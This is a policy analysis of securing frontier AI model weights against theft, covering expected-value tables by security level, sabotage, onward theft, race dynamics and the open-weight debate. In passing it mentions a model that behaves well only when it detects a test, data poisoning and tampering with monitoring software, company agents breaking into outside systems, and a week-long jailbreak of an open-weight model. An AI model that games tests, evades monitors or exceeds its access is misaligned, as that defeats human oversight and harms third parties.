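Some companies have aimed for roughly this level. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), set a similar target for a more dangerous class of models. Under that policy, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant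 expense. In the example, this is too weak for harms of the assumed size but would be good enough if they were half as large.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* also makes the stronger claim that a leak of such weights would be disastrous because attackers would keep finding ways to strip out the safeguards. If every thief did 400 units of harm, training would be worthwhile only at SL5, where the total would be +32. But stripping out the safeguards shows only that a thief can misuse the model. The amount of harm depends on the thief's aims and hardware.

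### Delay, lost research and sabotage

The formula treats harm as proportional to the months gained, which is only roughly true. It works for a disaster that might happen in any month, as long as the chance is small. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of causing one each month, the chance over five months is 4.9 percent, almost five times as high. The formula works less well if the model speeds up research, because each extra month then adds more harm than the one before.

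The benefit needs the same adjustment for time. If another company would have released an equal model two months later, this one adds only two months of benefit. The worked example does not account for other developers.

Security also slows research, because researchers must wait for approvals, work without the internet and share results with fewer colleagues. This applies to safety research too, much of which requires wide access to the newest model. In the example, SL4 stops being worthwhile if these restrictions destroy more than 31 of the 100 units of benefit, and SL5 if they destroy more than 82.

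A developer may be able to delay training until its security improves. Suppose waiting a year would let it reach SL4 but reduce the benefit by 30 units. Training at SL3 today is worth −60, and training at SL4 next year is worth 70 − 69, or +1. Waiting is better unless the harms are less than about a third of the assumed values. The developer would have to use the year to look for existing intruders as well as to keep new ones out, since RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. An intruder already inside could take the new model as soon as it is finished.

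A state with access to a developer's systems could sabotage the model without stealing the weights, by planting misleading examples in the training data or tampering with the software that monitors the model. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent this, and limiting incoming data is less practical because training needs so much of it. An attacker who wanted to cause a catastrophe might find sabotage easier than copying out terabytes of data. So even if most states would rather have a copy of the model than damage a rival, estimates of the harm from weak security that count only theft are likely to be too low.

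*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI in the United States, would have a regulator decide whether a developer may begin training, partly to protect against theft. Deciding before training makes sense because a rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent earlier thefts. But the regulator would have to estimate the same unknown quantities as the developer. Its main advantage would be that it could inspect the company's security, which outsiders can't do now.

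### Are thieves less careful?

Bengio and colleagues' argument that thieves escape the pressures on companies fits criminals best. Insiders are harder to judge because the harm depends on who receives the weights. An employee who sells them to a gang and one who hands them to a foreign intelligence service are both insiders on RAND's scale, but the results would be very different. If half the thefts in the table's first row delivered the model to a state that did 150 units of harm, the average for that row would fall from 400 to 275, and SL3 would still be the most valuable step.

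States and gangs differ in how carefully they would guard a stolen model, test it and restrain its use. A state has good reasons to guard the model closely, including to hide the theft, but RAND points to severe breaches even at US intelligence agencies.

A thief is also at a disadvantage in testing the model, because it gets the weights without the people who know how the model fails, and perhaps without their test results. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, the developer's staff may have spent months learning to recognize the signs of this, and the thief's staff would have to learn them independently. But a state agency has no launch date or waiting customers, so it could test for longer than a company does if its rivals allowed it the time.

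Restraint is the area where a state is most likely to do worse than the developer, because it probably stole the model for uses the developer forbids. But a state might give its copy to a few thousand vetted officials, whereas a company sells access to millions of strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. Misuse by outsiders could therefore be rarer with the stolen copy, even if the state itself used it for espionage or sabotage.

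The developer's own conduct also affects the comparison. Agents belonging to several leading companies broke into outside systems in 2026, so those companies do not meet a high standard of care in every respect. A developer's carelessness should lower the benefit in the formula, which makes training look worse, but it does not make theft less harmful.

The argument holds even if thieves are as careful as developers. A thief that tests a model thoroughly and guards it well can still do great harm by using it to attack hospitals, while a reckless thief with one server and no plan might do little harm. Assuming that thieves are careless mainly helps predict accidents, such as a loss of control or a second theft. The thief's aims and hardware matter more for deliberate harm.

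### The worst holder and the strongest rival

For a harm that one holder can cause alone, such as a pandemic, the least careful holder matters most. Suppose ten careful holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of letting this happen in a year, which makes their combined risk about 1 percent. Adding one careless holder with a 5 percent chance would raise the total to almost 6 percent.

Theft can also cause harm by speeding up a race between countries. If a rival country steals a model and uses it to build stronger ones, the leader may respond by testing less and deploying sooner. A criminal gang lacks the processors to build stronger models, so its theft would not cause this. The danger of racing comes from the most capable rival, even if that rival guards and tests its copy well.

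*Certified Safe* focuses mainly on capable rivals, calling theft by a well-resourced actor "the most worrying possibility". It argues that, given America's lead, losing a future model with greater military uses would be disastrous. To see how much this ranking matters, we can swap the harms in the worked example, assigning 400 to a leading state and 100 to criminals, though these numbers are still illustrative.

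| Which theft does 400 units of harm | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals or insiders | −200 | −60 | +31 | +82 |
| Theft by a leading state | −380 | −285 | −116 | +37 |
| Either | −470 | −300 | −119 | +37 |

If a leading state is the main danger, only SL5 makes training worthwhile, and SL3 becomes the least valuable step. People who disagree about how much security a developer needs may therefore be disagreeing about which harm is worse.

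For today's models, the case for defending against criminals first looks stronger, because a leading state could soon build equally capable models without stealing anything, while a small group that wanted a weapon might not be able to. Priority would shift toward defending against states if a model could do much of the work of AI research. A developer that expects to build such a model within a few years can't wait until then to start on SL4 and SL5 security.

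One can also argue that a rival's theft could make the world safer. Theodore Hall, one of the physicists who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, later said he did so because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Someone who thinks that no single company or country should control the most powerful AI might see some good in a second holder. In the formula, that would make the harm from one thief smaller, or even negative.

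But a balance of power deters only if each side knows what the other has, so a thief that hides its theft loses that deterrence. Even a known balance could lead to a race instead of restraint. Relying on theft would also mean that the second holder is whoever has the best hackers, which is a poor way to choose one.

### When somebody robs the thief

Even if a developer keeps criminals out, they may get the weights from a state that stole them. Suppose any state with a stolen copy has a 20 percent chance of losing it to criminals. At SL4, the chance that criminals end up with the weights then rises from 1 percent to nearly 13 percent, and the value of training falls from +31 to −16. The value turns negative once a state's chance of losing its copy passes about 13 percent. If criminals get the weights three months later, they gain two months instead of five, and the harm they do falls from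 400 to 160.

| Security level of the developer | No onward theft | 20% chance, immediate | 20% chance, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | −200 | −278 | −231 |
| SL3 | −60 | −146 | −95 |
| SL4 | +31 | −16 | +12 |
| SL5 | +82 | +68 | +77 |

Onward theft makes SL4 more valuable, because SL4 is the first level that keeps some states out, which leaves criminals fewer places to steal a copy from. If onward theft is immediate, moving from SL3 to SL4 is worth about 130 units instead of 91. The table may slightly understate SL4's value, since the states that can defeat it are the most capable and probably protect their secrets better than weaker states do.

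Hacking tools do pass from one holder to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, which are ways to break into a device through a software flaw. In February 2025, Google's researchers found a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites, but only against selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever they were and searched them for cryptocurrency to steal.

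Each new holder that Google observed used the kit less selectively than the last, which is consistent with the argument about careless thieves. The security company iVerify, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), called the criminal campaign the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. iVerify also found similarities between the kit and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. Nobody has established how the kit passed from one holder to the next. Google's researchers suspect a market in second-hand exploits. If so, some holders may have sold it on purpose.

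The kit took about ten months to get from its first known user to the criminals. If stolen weights spread that slowly, the criminals would often gain nothing, because open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within four to seven months. The spread of stolen weights to criminals would then matter only for abilities that open-weight models are slow to acquire and for models that a company never releases. But Google's dates show when researchers noticed each group, and the kit may have changed hands well before that.

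### The leaked NSA tools

The best-known theft of a state's hacking tools is a harder test. In August 2016 an unknown group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing samples of tools from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a hacking operation widely linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers offered the rest to the highest bidder, then on 14 April 2017 released a large collection for free, including EternalBlue, which breaks into Windows computers over a network.

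Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. NotPetya, which also used leaked tools, followed in June. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

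The NSA lost its tools despite having strong reasons to protect them and more resources than almost any other agency, which weakens the hope that a state will guard a dangerous file well. We can't estimate the chance of a second theft from one famous leak, because it reveals little about how many similar files stay safe, but the leak does make it hard to argue that the chance is zero.

The leak also complicates the ranking of thieves. The US government blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military, so the worst damage from the leak came from states rather than ordinary criminals. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. The attack spread far beyond its target. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk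 alone lost $300 million, although the security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. A state thief can be as careless as a gang and have far more resources, which is a reason to doubt the 150 and 100 units of harm in the worked example.

Symantec's *Buckeye* describes another state-linked group, a Chinese espionage group that was quietly using a version of one of the tools by March 2016, over a year before the main leak. Symantec found it in attacks on a handful of organisations in places such as Hong Kong, Belgium and Luxembourg, and thought the most likely motive was stealing information. The group seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its tools until at least September 2018. Symantec thinks the group may have passed them on.

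For a year, at least one foreign group had some of the NSA's methods, and the visible damage was small. Within eleven weeks of the free release, two attacks had spread around the world. This supports limiting how many parties get a dangerous file, even if one or two foreign states already have it. It is weaker evidence for SL3, because the Shadow Brokers gave the tools to everybody at once, and the two states that did the most damage could have been among the thieves that SL3 fails to stop.

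Stolen weights are more dangerous than stolen exploits in some ways and less dangerous in others. An exploit stops working on any computer that has the fix, and the fix for EternalBlue was available before WannaCry spread. Nobody can issue an update that disables a stolen model. Defenders can only fix flaws one at a time, while the thief keeps using the model to find more.

But an exploit is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer. An attacker could download the NSA's tools in minutes and infect thousands of machines at almost no cost. A frontier model fills terabytes and needs at least one expensive server, so fewer people could use it even if it were released for free. It would also be harder to steal again from a state, since the thief would have to move the whole file out of the state's network unnoticed.

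Using an exploit can also let the target copy it. Symantec's preferred explanation is that the Chinese group watched an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from the captured network traffic. Theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider fitted the technical evidence less well. By contrast, a model running in a state's own data centre sends its victims only its output, which might help them train a weaker imitation but doesn't contain the weights.

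## Does it still matter which developer trains the model first?

A developer that considers a model dangerous may still decide to train it, because a less careful developer might otherwise train it first. People often shorten this argument to "better us than them". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, applies the argument to countries, claiming that a good outcome depends "in part on where the most capable systems are built first". The paper cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from the comparison, but developers do differ in how careful they are.

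The argument compares what each developer would do with the model, so it assumes that the model stays with whoever trains it.

### How theft narrows the gap

Suppose a model would be worth +60 if only a careful developer held it, −40 if only a careless one did, and −80 if it were stolen from either. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the single-developer calculation. With a 90 percent chance that the weights are not stolen, the careful developer's model has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 80, or +46, and the careless developer's has an expected value of −44.

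| Chance that the weights stay put | Careful developer | Careless developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +60 | −40 | 100 |
| 90% | +46 | −44 | 90 |
| 60% | +4 | −56 | 60 |
| 20% | −52 | −72 | 20 |

If the careful developer has only a 20 percent chance of keeping its weights secure, choosing it over the other developer gains 20 units instead of 90, and the world would be better off if neither trained the model. The careful developer's model does net harm when that chance is below about 57 percent.

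The gap narrows partly because a thief can cheaply undo the training that makes the American models refuse. Most of the difference between 94 and 8 percent in the DeepSeek test would therefore disappear after a theft.

The careless developer can be the better choice if its security is stronger. For example, a careful developer with a 20 percent chance of keeping its weights (−52) is a worse choice than a careless one with a 90 percent chance (−44). Against that careless developer, the careful one is the better choice only if its chance is above about 26 percent.

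These results depend heavily on giving every theft the same value of −80, which assumes that what the developer does no longer matters once the model is stolen. That is reasonable for a pandemic or a loss of control, but less reasonable for smaller harms, because the developer goes on doing good or harm with its own copy. If theft simply added 140 units of harm, the careful developer's model would still be worth −80 after a theft, but the careless developer's would be worth −180. The careful developer would then be 100 units better at every level of security, although weak security would still make both outcomes bad.

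Theft makes the choice of developer unimportant only if the worst thing a thief might do is much worse than anything either developer would do.

### What the first developer keeps

The example also assumes that only one of the two developers trains the model, when in practice the second usually trains its own some months after the first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses the AI race as a coordination failure, points out that a conqueror can hold captured territory, whereas others can copy, steal or rediscover an AI capability. Winner-takes-all assumptions, such as Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026), may therefore be mistaken. Anthropic also thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

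Anthropic supports its case with Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, the company argues, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. This is plausible, but a spy who stole Mythos Preview before its release would have given the party almost the same access. The paper's three policy proposals cover chip controls, distillation and exports of American AI, and none would protect model weights.

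The first developer keeps some advantages after a theft. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Stealing the model wouldn't have undone those repairs. A careless developer might not have given defenders early access, which is a good reason to care who trains the model first even when security is poor.

### The unilateralist's curse

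Each developer has to judge for itself whether its model would do good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed what happens when any one of several parties can act alone on such a judgement. They found that even parties who all want what is best for everyone will act too often, because the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done earlier. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

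In their analysis, each party's estimate is the true value of the act plus an independent random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the highest estimate, even if the average is quite accurate. If p is the chance that one party mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of N parties does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation (the typical size of the errors), p is about 16 percent. The chance that somebody acts is then 29 percent with two parties, 50 percent with four, and 58 percent with five.

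Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the act doesn't depend on who undertakes it. A developer that says "better us than them" rejects this assumption. With strong security it can be right to do so, since in the example above one developer's model is worth +46 and the other's −44. A careful developer that is more optimistic than its rivals may be judging its own model correctly, in which case deferring to the group's average would be a mistake.

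With weak security, the values are −52 and −72, so training the model is harmful whichever developer does it, and the harm is similar in either case. The curse therefore applies again, but only partly, because the values still differ by 20 units. If five developers consider training such a model and their estimates are typically off by about 60 units, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead in good faith is better than even.

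The mistake could easily be about security itself. Suppose the weights have a 50 percent chance of remaining secure, so that even the careful developer's model is worth −10. If each of four careful developers has a 30 percent chance of overestimating its security enough to think the model worth training, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will train it. The developer that goes ahead will tend to be one that has overestimated its security.

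Bostrom and colleagues recommend that parties in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, vote, or follow an existing institution. Each can also set a higher threshold for acting. In one calculation with four parties, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues also mention American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

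Remedies for the unilateralist's curse, such as a vote among developers, do little against thieves. In the curse, the party with the most favourable opinion of an act is the one that does it, and it means well. Thieves need only the skill to break in and a reason to do so, and they may want the weights even if they believe the world would be better without them. A vote could stop developers from creating the weights, but once the weights exist, only security limits who else gets them. Potential thieves may also outnumber developers. Perhaps five companies can train a given model, but at SL2 many criminal groups, employees and states could steal it.

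### Why danger can make developers hurry

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal analysis of the race to build artificial general intelligence, finds, surprisingly, that developers who each think they are safer than their rivals are willing to act sooner the worse a catastrophe would be.

A worse potential catastrophe can give a developer more reason to hurry if it thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it wins the race and 20 percent if its rival does. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, winning reduces the expected loss by 100. If the loss is 2,000, winning reduces it by 200, so the developer has twice as much reason to hurry. The rival may also believe it is the safer of the two, in which case at least one of them is wrong. If both thought they were equally safe, the size of the loss would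 not affect how much either preferred winning to losing. A planner acting for everybody would still count the full loss and wait longer.

Expecting theft should weaken this motive. If the developer expected thieves to obtain the model whoever won, it might put the risk at 28 percent if it wins and 30 percent if it loses. Winning would then avoid only a fifth as much risk as it would without theft, and the overall risk would be higher. But a developer that wrongly trusts its defences will hurry as before.

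### One leak among several developers

So far this report has considered theft from only one developer. If three developers have similar models and each model has an independent 10 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 20 percent. If all three do, it falls to 3 percent.

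Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a "collective-action problem" for this reason. One developer's measures, in its view, lose much of their social value if others don't match them. The size of the loss depends on how likely theft is:

| Developers that have cut their risk to 1% | Chance of at least one theft if the others' risk is 10% | If the others' risk is 50% |
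|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 88% |
| One | 20% | 75% |
| Two | 12% | 51% |
| All three | 3% | 3% |

When each developer's risk starts at 10 percent, the first to improve its security lowers the total risk by 7 percentage points and the last lowers it by 9, so a developer acting alone achieves most of the reduction it could. When each starts at 50 percent, the first lowers the total by 12 points and the last by 48. The collective-action problem is therefore serious mainly where security is poor, or where the attacker is a state that breaks into most companies it targets.

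These figures treat the thefts as independent. If a thief can make only one attempt and picks the weakest target, improvements by two of the three developers would not reduce the chance of theft until the third also improved. But if different thieves steal from different developers and each theft does further harm, preventing each one is about equally valuable, and a developer's improvements help even if the others haven't improved.

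Google put its view more strongly in the 2026 version of its framework, which describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applies them. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost, Google recommends SL4, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only "Security Level 2+", RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It expects automated defence to limit the harm from a theft, and thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much.

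The framework also lets Google accept a lower security level than it recommends, for example if Google's security is at least as strong as what other developers apply to similar models. This makes sense for a single company, because protecting a capability achieves little if a thief can easily get it elsewhere. But if three companies at SL2 all followed this reasoning, each could cite the other two and none would have to improve.

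### A developer well ahead of its rivals

While only one developer has a capability, thieves can steal it only from that developer, so the risk of theft depends on that developer's security alone. If it cuts its risk from 50 to 1 percent, the total risk falls by the full 49 points, compared with 12 points if two poorly guarded rivals had the same capability.

Google's exception is consistent with this, because it covers models whose capabilities others already have. A leader's newest model would not qualify. Stealing that model would also save a thief the most time, so that is where the leader's own security matters most.

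The leading developer is alone only until an open-weight model or another closed developer catches up, which has recently taken months. After that, access to models this capable no longer depends on the leader's security alone. Developers can't be certain they are ahead, because rivals don't announce what they are using internally. But assuming that an equal model exists elsewhere gives a company an excuse for weaker security, so it would be safer to assume that none does until there is evidence of one.

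### Room to slow down

A lead can give a careful developer time to test a model, or to delay the next one, without losing first place. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. It expects that a close race would push companies to release models with too little testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

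The current lead is probably shorter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated it at six to nine months. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to improve their control of AI systems. By Sacks' estimate, a year's delay by American companies alone would use up the whole lead, and Kumari reports that Amodei accepts this constraint.

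Theft can erase a developer's lead even if the developer hasn't slowed down. Suppose the leader finishes a model at month 0 that can do much of the work of AI research, and its rival would finish an equal one at month 8. If the leader tests its model for six months before using it to build a successor, it starts on the successor two months ahead of its rival. But if the rival has a stolen copy running at month 1 and starts building immediately, the leader starts five months behind.

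This scenario is close to the worst case because it assumes the rival has enough processors to use the model fully. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A thief that short of chips would take much longer to build a successor, so export controls may help the leading developer stay ahead even if its security fails.

A leader may lose its freedom to slow down just by suspecting a theft. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival secretly has its weights, it has to assume that a long pause carries roughly a 30 percent chance of losing first place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, and a secretly stolen model is a hidden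 capability. In that model a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* a greater danger can bring the race forward. The difference may come from the developers' beliefs, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a common hazard and do not each think they are safer than the other.

The effect on the rival is harder to predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. A rival that catches up by theft might therefore become more careful, while a leader that it overtakes might become less careful. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in earlier rounds, so reckless choices by one side could lead the other to make them too. These results come from a game, so they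 can only suggest how a company or a government would behave.

The risk of theft also makes racing less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a developer could lose much of its lead if its weights were stolen, or even through less ambitious operations, so it should expect less benefit from getting ahead. The paper accepts that this argument is not conclusive, because developers might use AI to make their defences reliable. Nor does the argument reassure a leader that wants to slow down, since the same theft would let its rival catch up.

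According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to come with stronger protection against model theft, curbs on distillation and restrictions on chips for China. The combination makes sense because a slowdown gives thieves more time to steal the newest model before the leader has a better one. If the slowdown also gave the security team time to reach SL4, it could help protect the lead even while reducing it.

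Theft does much less to undermine another of Amodei's reasons for wanting to lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company's responsible practices attract staff and push competitors to copy them. Amodei thinks this works better when the company is in the lead, although he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. A thief who took Anthropic's weights would not gain its influence over recruits or competitors. But that influence reaches only companies that care about their reputations, and most potential thieves do not.

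## If the weights will be stolen anyway, is it better to publish them?

A developer that can't keep a determined state out of its network might conclude that secrecy is pointless and publish the weights. The case for publishing runs:

1. Capable states will steal closed models whatever the developer does.
2. Secrecy then mainly keeps the model from people who don't steal, such as allies, defenders and researchers.
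3. Publishing the weights therefore costs little, and it helps the defenders.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made an early version of this case in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Hasnain quotes the passage about theft in notes on the essay. Some people wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China, and Zuckerberg replied that this would fail and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies. He wrote that rivals are good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most tech companies do little to make it harder.

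He was right about the size of many models. One with 800 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. But somebody has to plug the drive in, and SL3's limits on staff access are meant to prevent that. Weak security in 2024 was as good a reason to improve it as to give up on it. Better security can lower the probability that a state steals the weights, whereas publishing them gives them to every state for certain.

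### What Meta has done since

Meta has wavered on publishing its weights. It had published its Llama models since February 2023, but *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the company published a family of small models for laptops and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

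Meta released a large open-weight model on 15 October (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). A few days earlier, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, it had announced a newer closed model that it considers a rival to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. So Meta published one model when it had a better one to sell. Even if it believed rival states would soon have the better one anyway, it saw some value in keeping it from everybody else.

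Zuckerberg's reasons have changed too. His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, bases the case for openness on a balance of power instead of on theft. He also writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that publishing gives up little, because a company that publishes a leading model loses its advantage on the first day.

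### The open letter of July 2026

Companies made the case for defenders in an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its site. The letter initially had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

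The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a published model and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also point out that intruders can breach closed models without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Many signatories, including chip makers and companies that host models for customers, would profit from more open models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest.

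The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where many people inspect the code, find flaws and fix them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that runs open-source software benefits from installing a security fix, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests.

The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, until the model produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. CBS News reported that Mindgard had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Outsiders found the weakness, as the signatories would expect, but even a prompt repair by Moonshot would not have reached the copies people had already downloaded. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the letter, concede in joint guidance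 for businesses that safeguards run by the provider are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's site three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought broad access to a dangerous capability was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he wanted each model tested before release to settle the question.

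### What Hugging Face needed an open model for

The best recent example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in. In its security incident disclosure, the company says it first tried leading models through their commercial services. It had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. No stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company.

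Zuckerberg cites the case as an example of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, which is useful but different from patching. It also writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Although AISI measured GLM-5.2 as four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, it was good enough. The case therefore supports having a capable open-weight model available, but gives little reason to publish the newest one. The hosted models' providers could also have avoided the trouble by offering vetted investigators a version with fewer refusals, though Hugging Face would then have had to send its sensitive data to another company.

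### Who ends up with a copy

Publication reaches many people who could not have stolen the model:

| Party | Kept at SL3 | Stolen by one state | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable states | Could probably steal it | One has a copy, and others could still steal one | Have a copy |
| Less capable states | Could steal it with some luck | Might get it from the thief | Have a copy |
| Criminal groups | Rarely get in | Might buy it or steal it from the thief | Have a copy |
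| Small groups and lone amateurs | Cannot get it | Get it only if somebody leaks it | Have a copy if they own the hardware |
| Defenders and researchers | Use the developer's service | Use the developer's service | Have a copy |

The hardware needed to run large models excludes fewer amateurs than it used to. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta runs it on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. The model uses only 42 billion of those parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, Apple's stated memory speed of 1.2 terabytes a second allows roughly 30 tokens a second. At that rate, one person at home could generate the 50 million tokens of a long automated hacking campaign in about three weeks.

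In the worked example of a model that does 100 units of good in the developer's hands, the expected harm from theft at SL3 was 160. If the developer publishes the weights, all three kinds of thief are certain to have them, and the harm is 400 + 150 + 100, or 650. Defenders would have to gain enough to offset the extra 490 units. The table also covers the version in which a leading state, not criminals, does 400 units of harm.

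| Who does 400 units of harm | Harm if kept at SL3 | Harm at SL3 if states are certain to steal it | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or insiders | 160 | 270 | 650 |
| A leading state | 385 | 555 | 650 |

Someone who mainly fears criminals should reject the case for publishing even if every capable state is certain to steal the model. Publishing would still add 380 units of harm, so defenders would have to gain almost four times the model's whole original benefit. For someone who mainly fears a leading state, defenders would have to gain only 95 units, which is much more plausible. People disagree about publishing largely because they disagree about who is dangerous, as they did about security levels.

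These figures are somewhat biased towards publication, because the 400 units were for a single criminal group and publication would give the model to all such groups. But a state's stolen copy may do less harm if the state's targets have the same model, and any reduction would count towards the defenders' gain.

### Which capabilities could be worth publishing?

The signatories and Amodei agree that publishing is good for ordinary skills such as translation and routine programming. Publishing a model with a dangerous skill does little harm if other open-weight models already have that skill. If Meta is right that Muse Spark Open is about level with the leading Chinese open-weight models, criminals gained little from its release.

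**Hacking** is the dangerous skill most favorable to defenders, because once somebody fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is protected from it. Zuckerberg argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that everybody's systems would become more secure if everybody had that ability. He expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

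But defenders have to repair millions of systems, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't been repaired. Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the situation currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. The WannaCry attack succeeded although Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier. Zuckerberg seems to accept part of this, since he wants companies to give the government early versions of new models so that it can harden critical systems before release. If defenders need a head start, publishing the weights to everyone at once doesn't help them enough.

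Publishing a model with strong hacking skills makes more sense after defenders have used it for some months. Rescorla adds that sophisticated attackers already have open models powerful enough for many purposes, and that stopping them from misusing those models is impractical. So withholding a model does little good once anyone can download one that is at least as skilled.

The case for publishing is weakest in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute, as it did even in the best case, the Covid-19 vaccines. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge.

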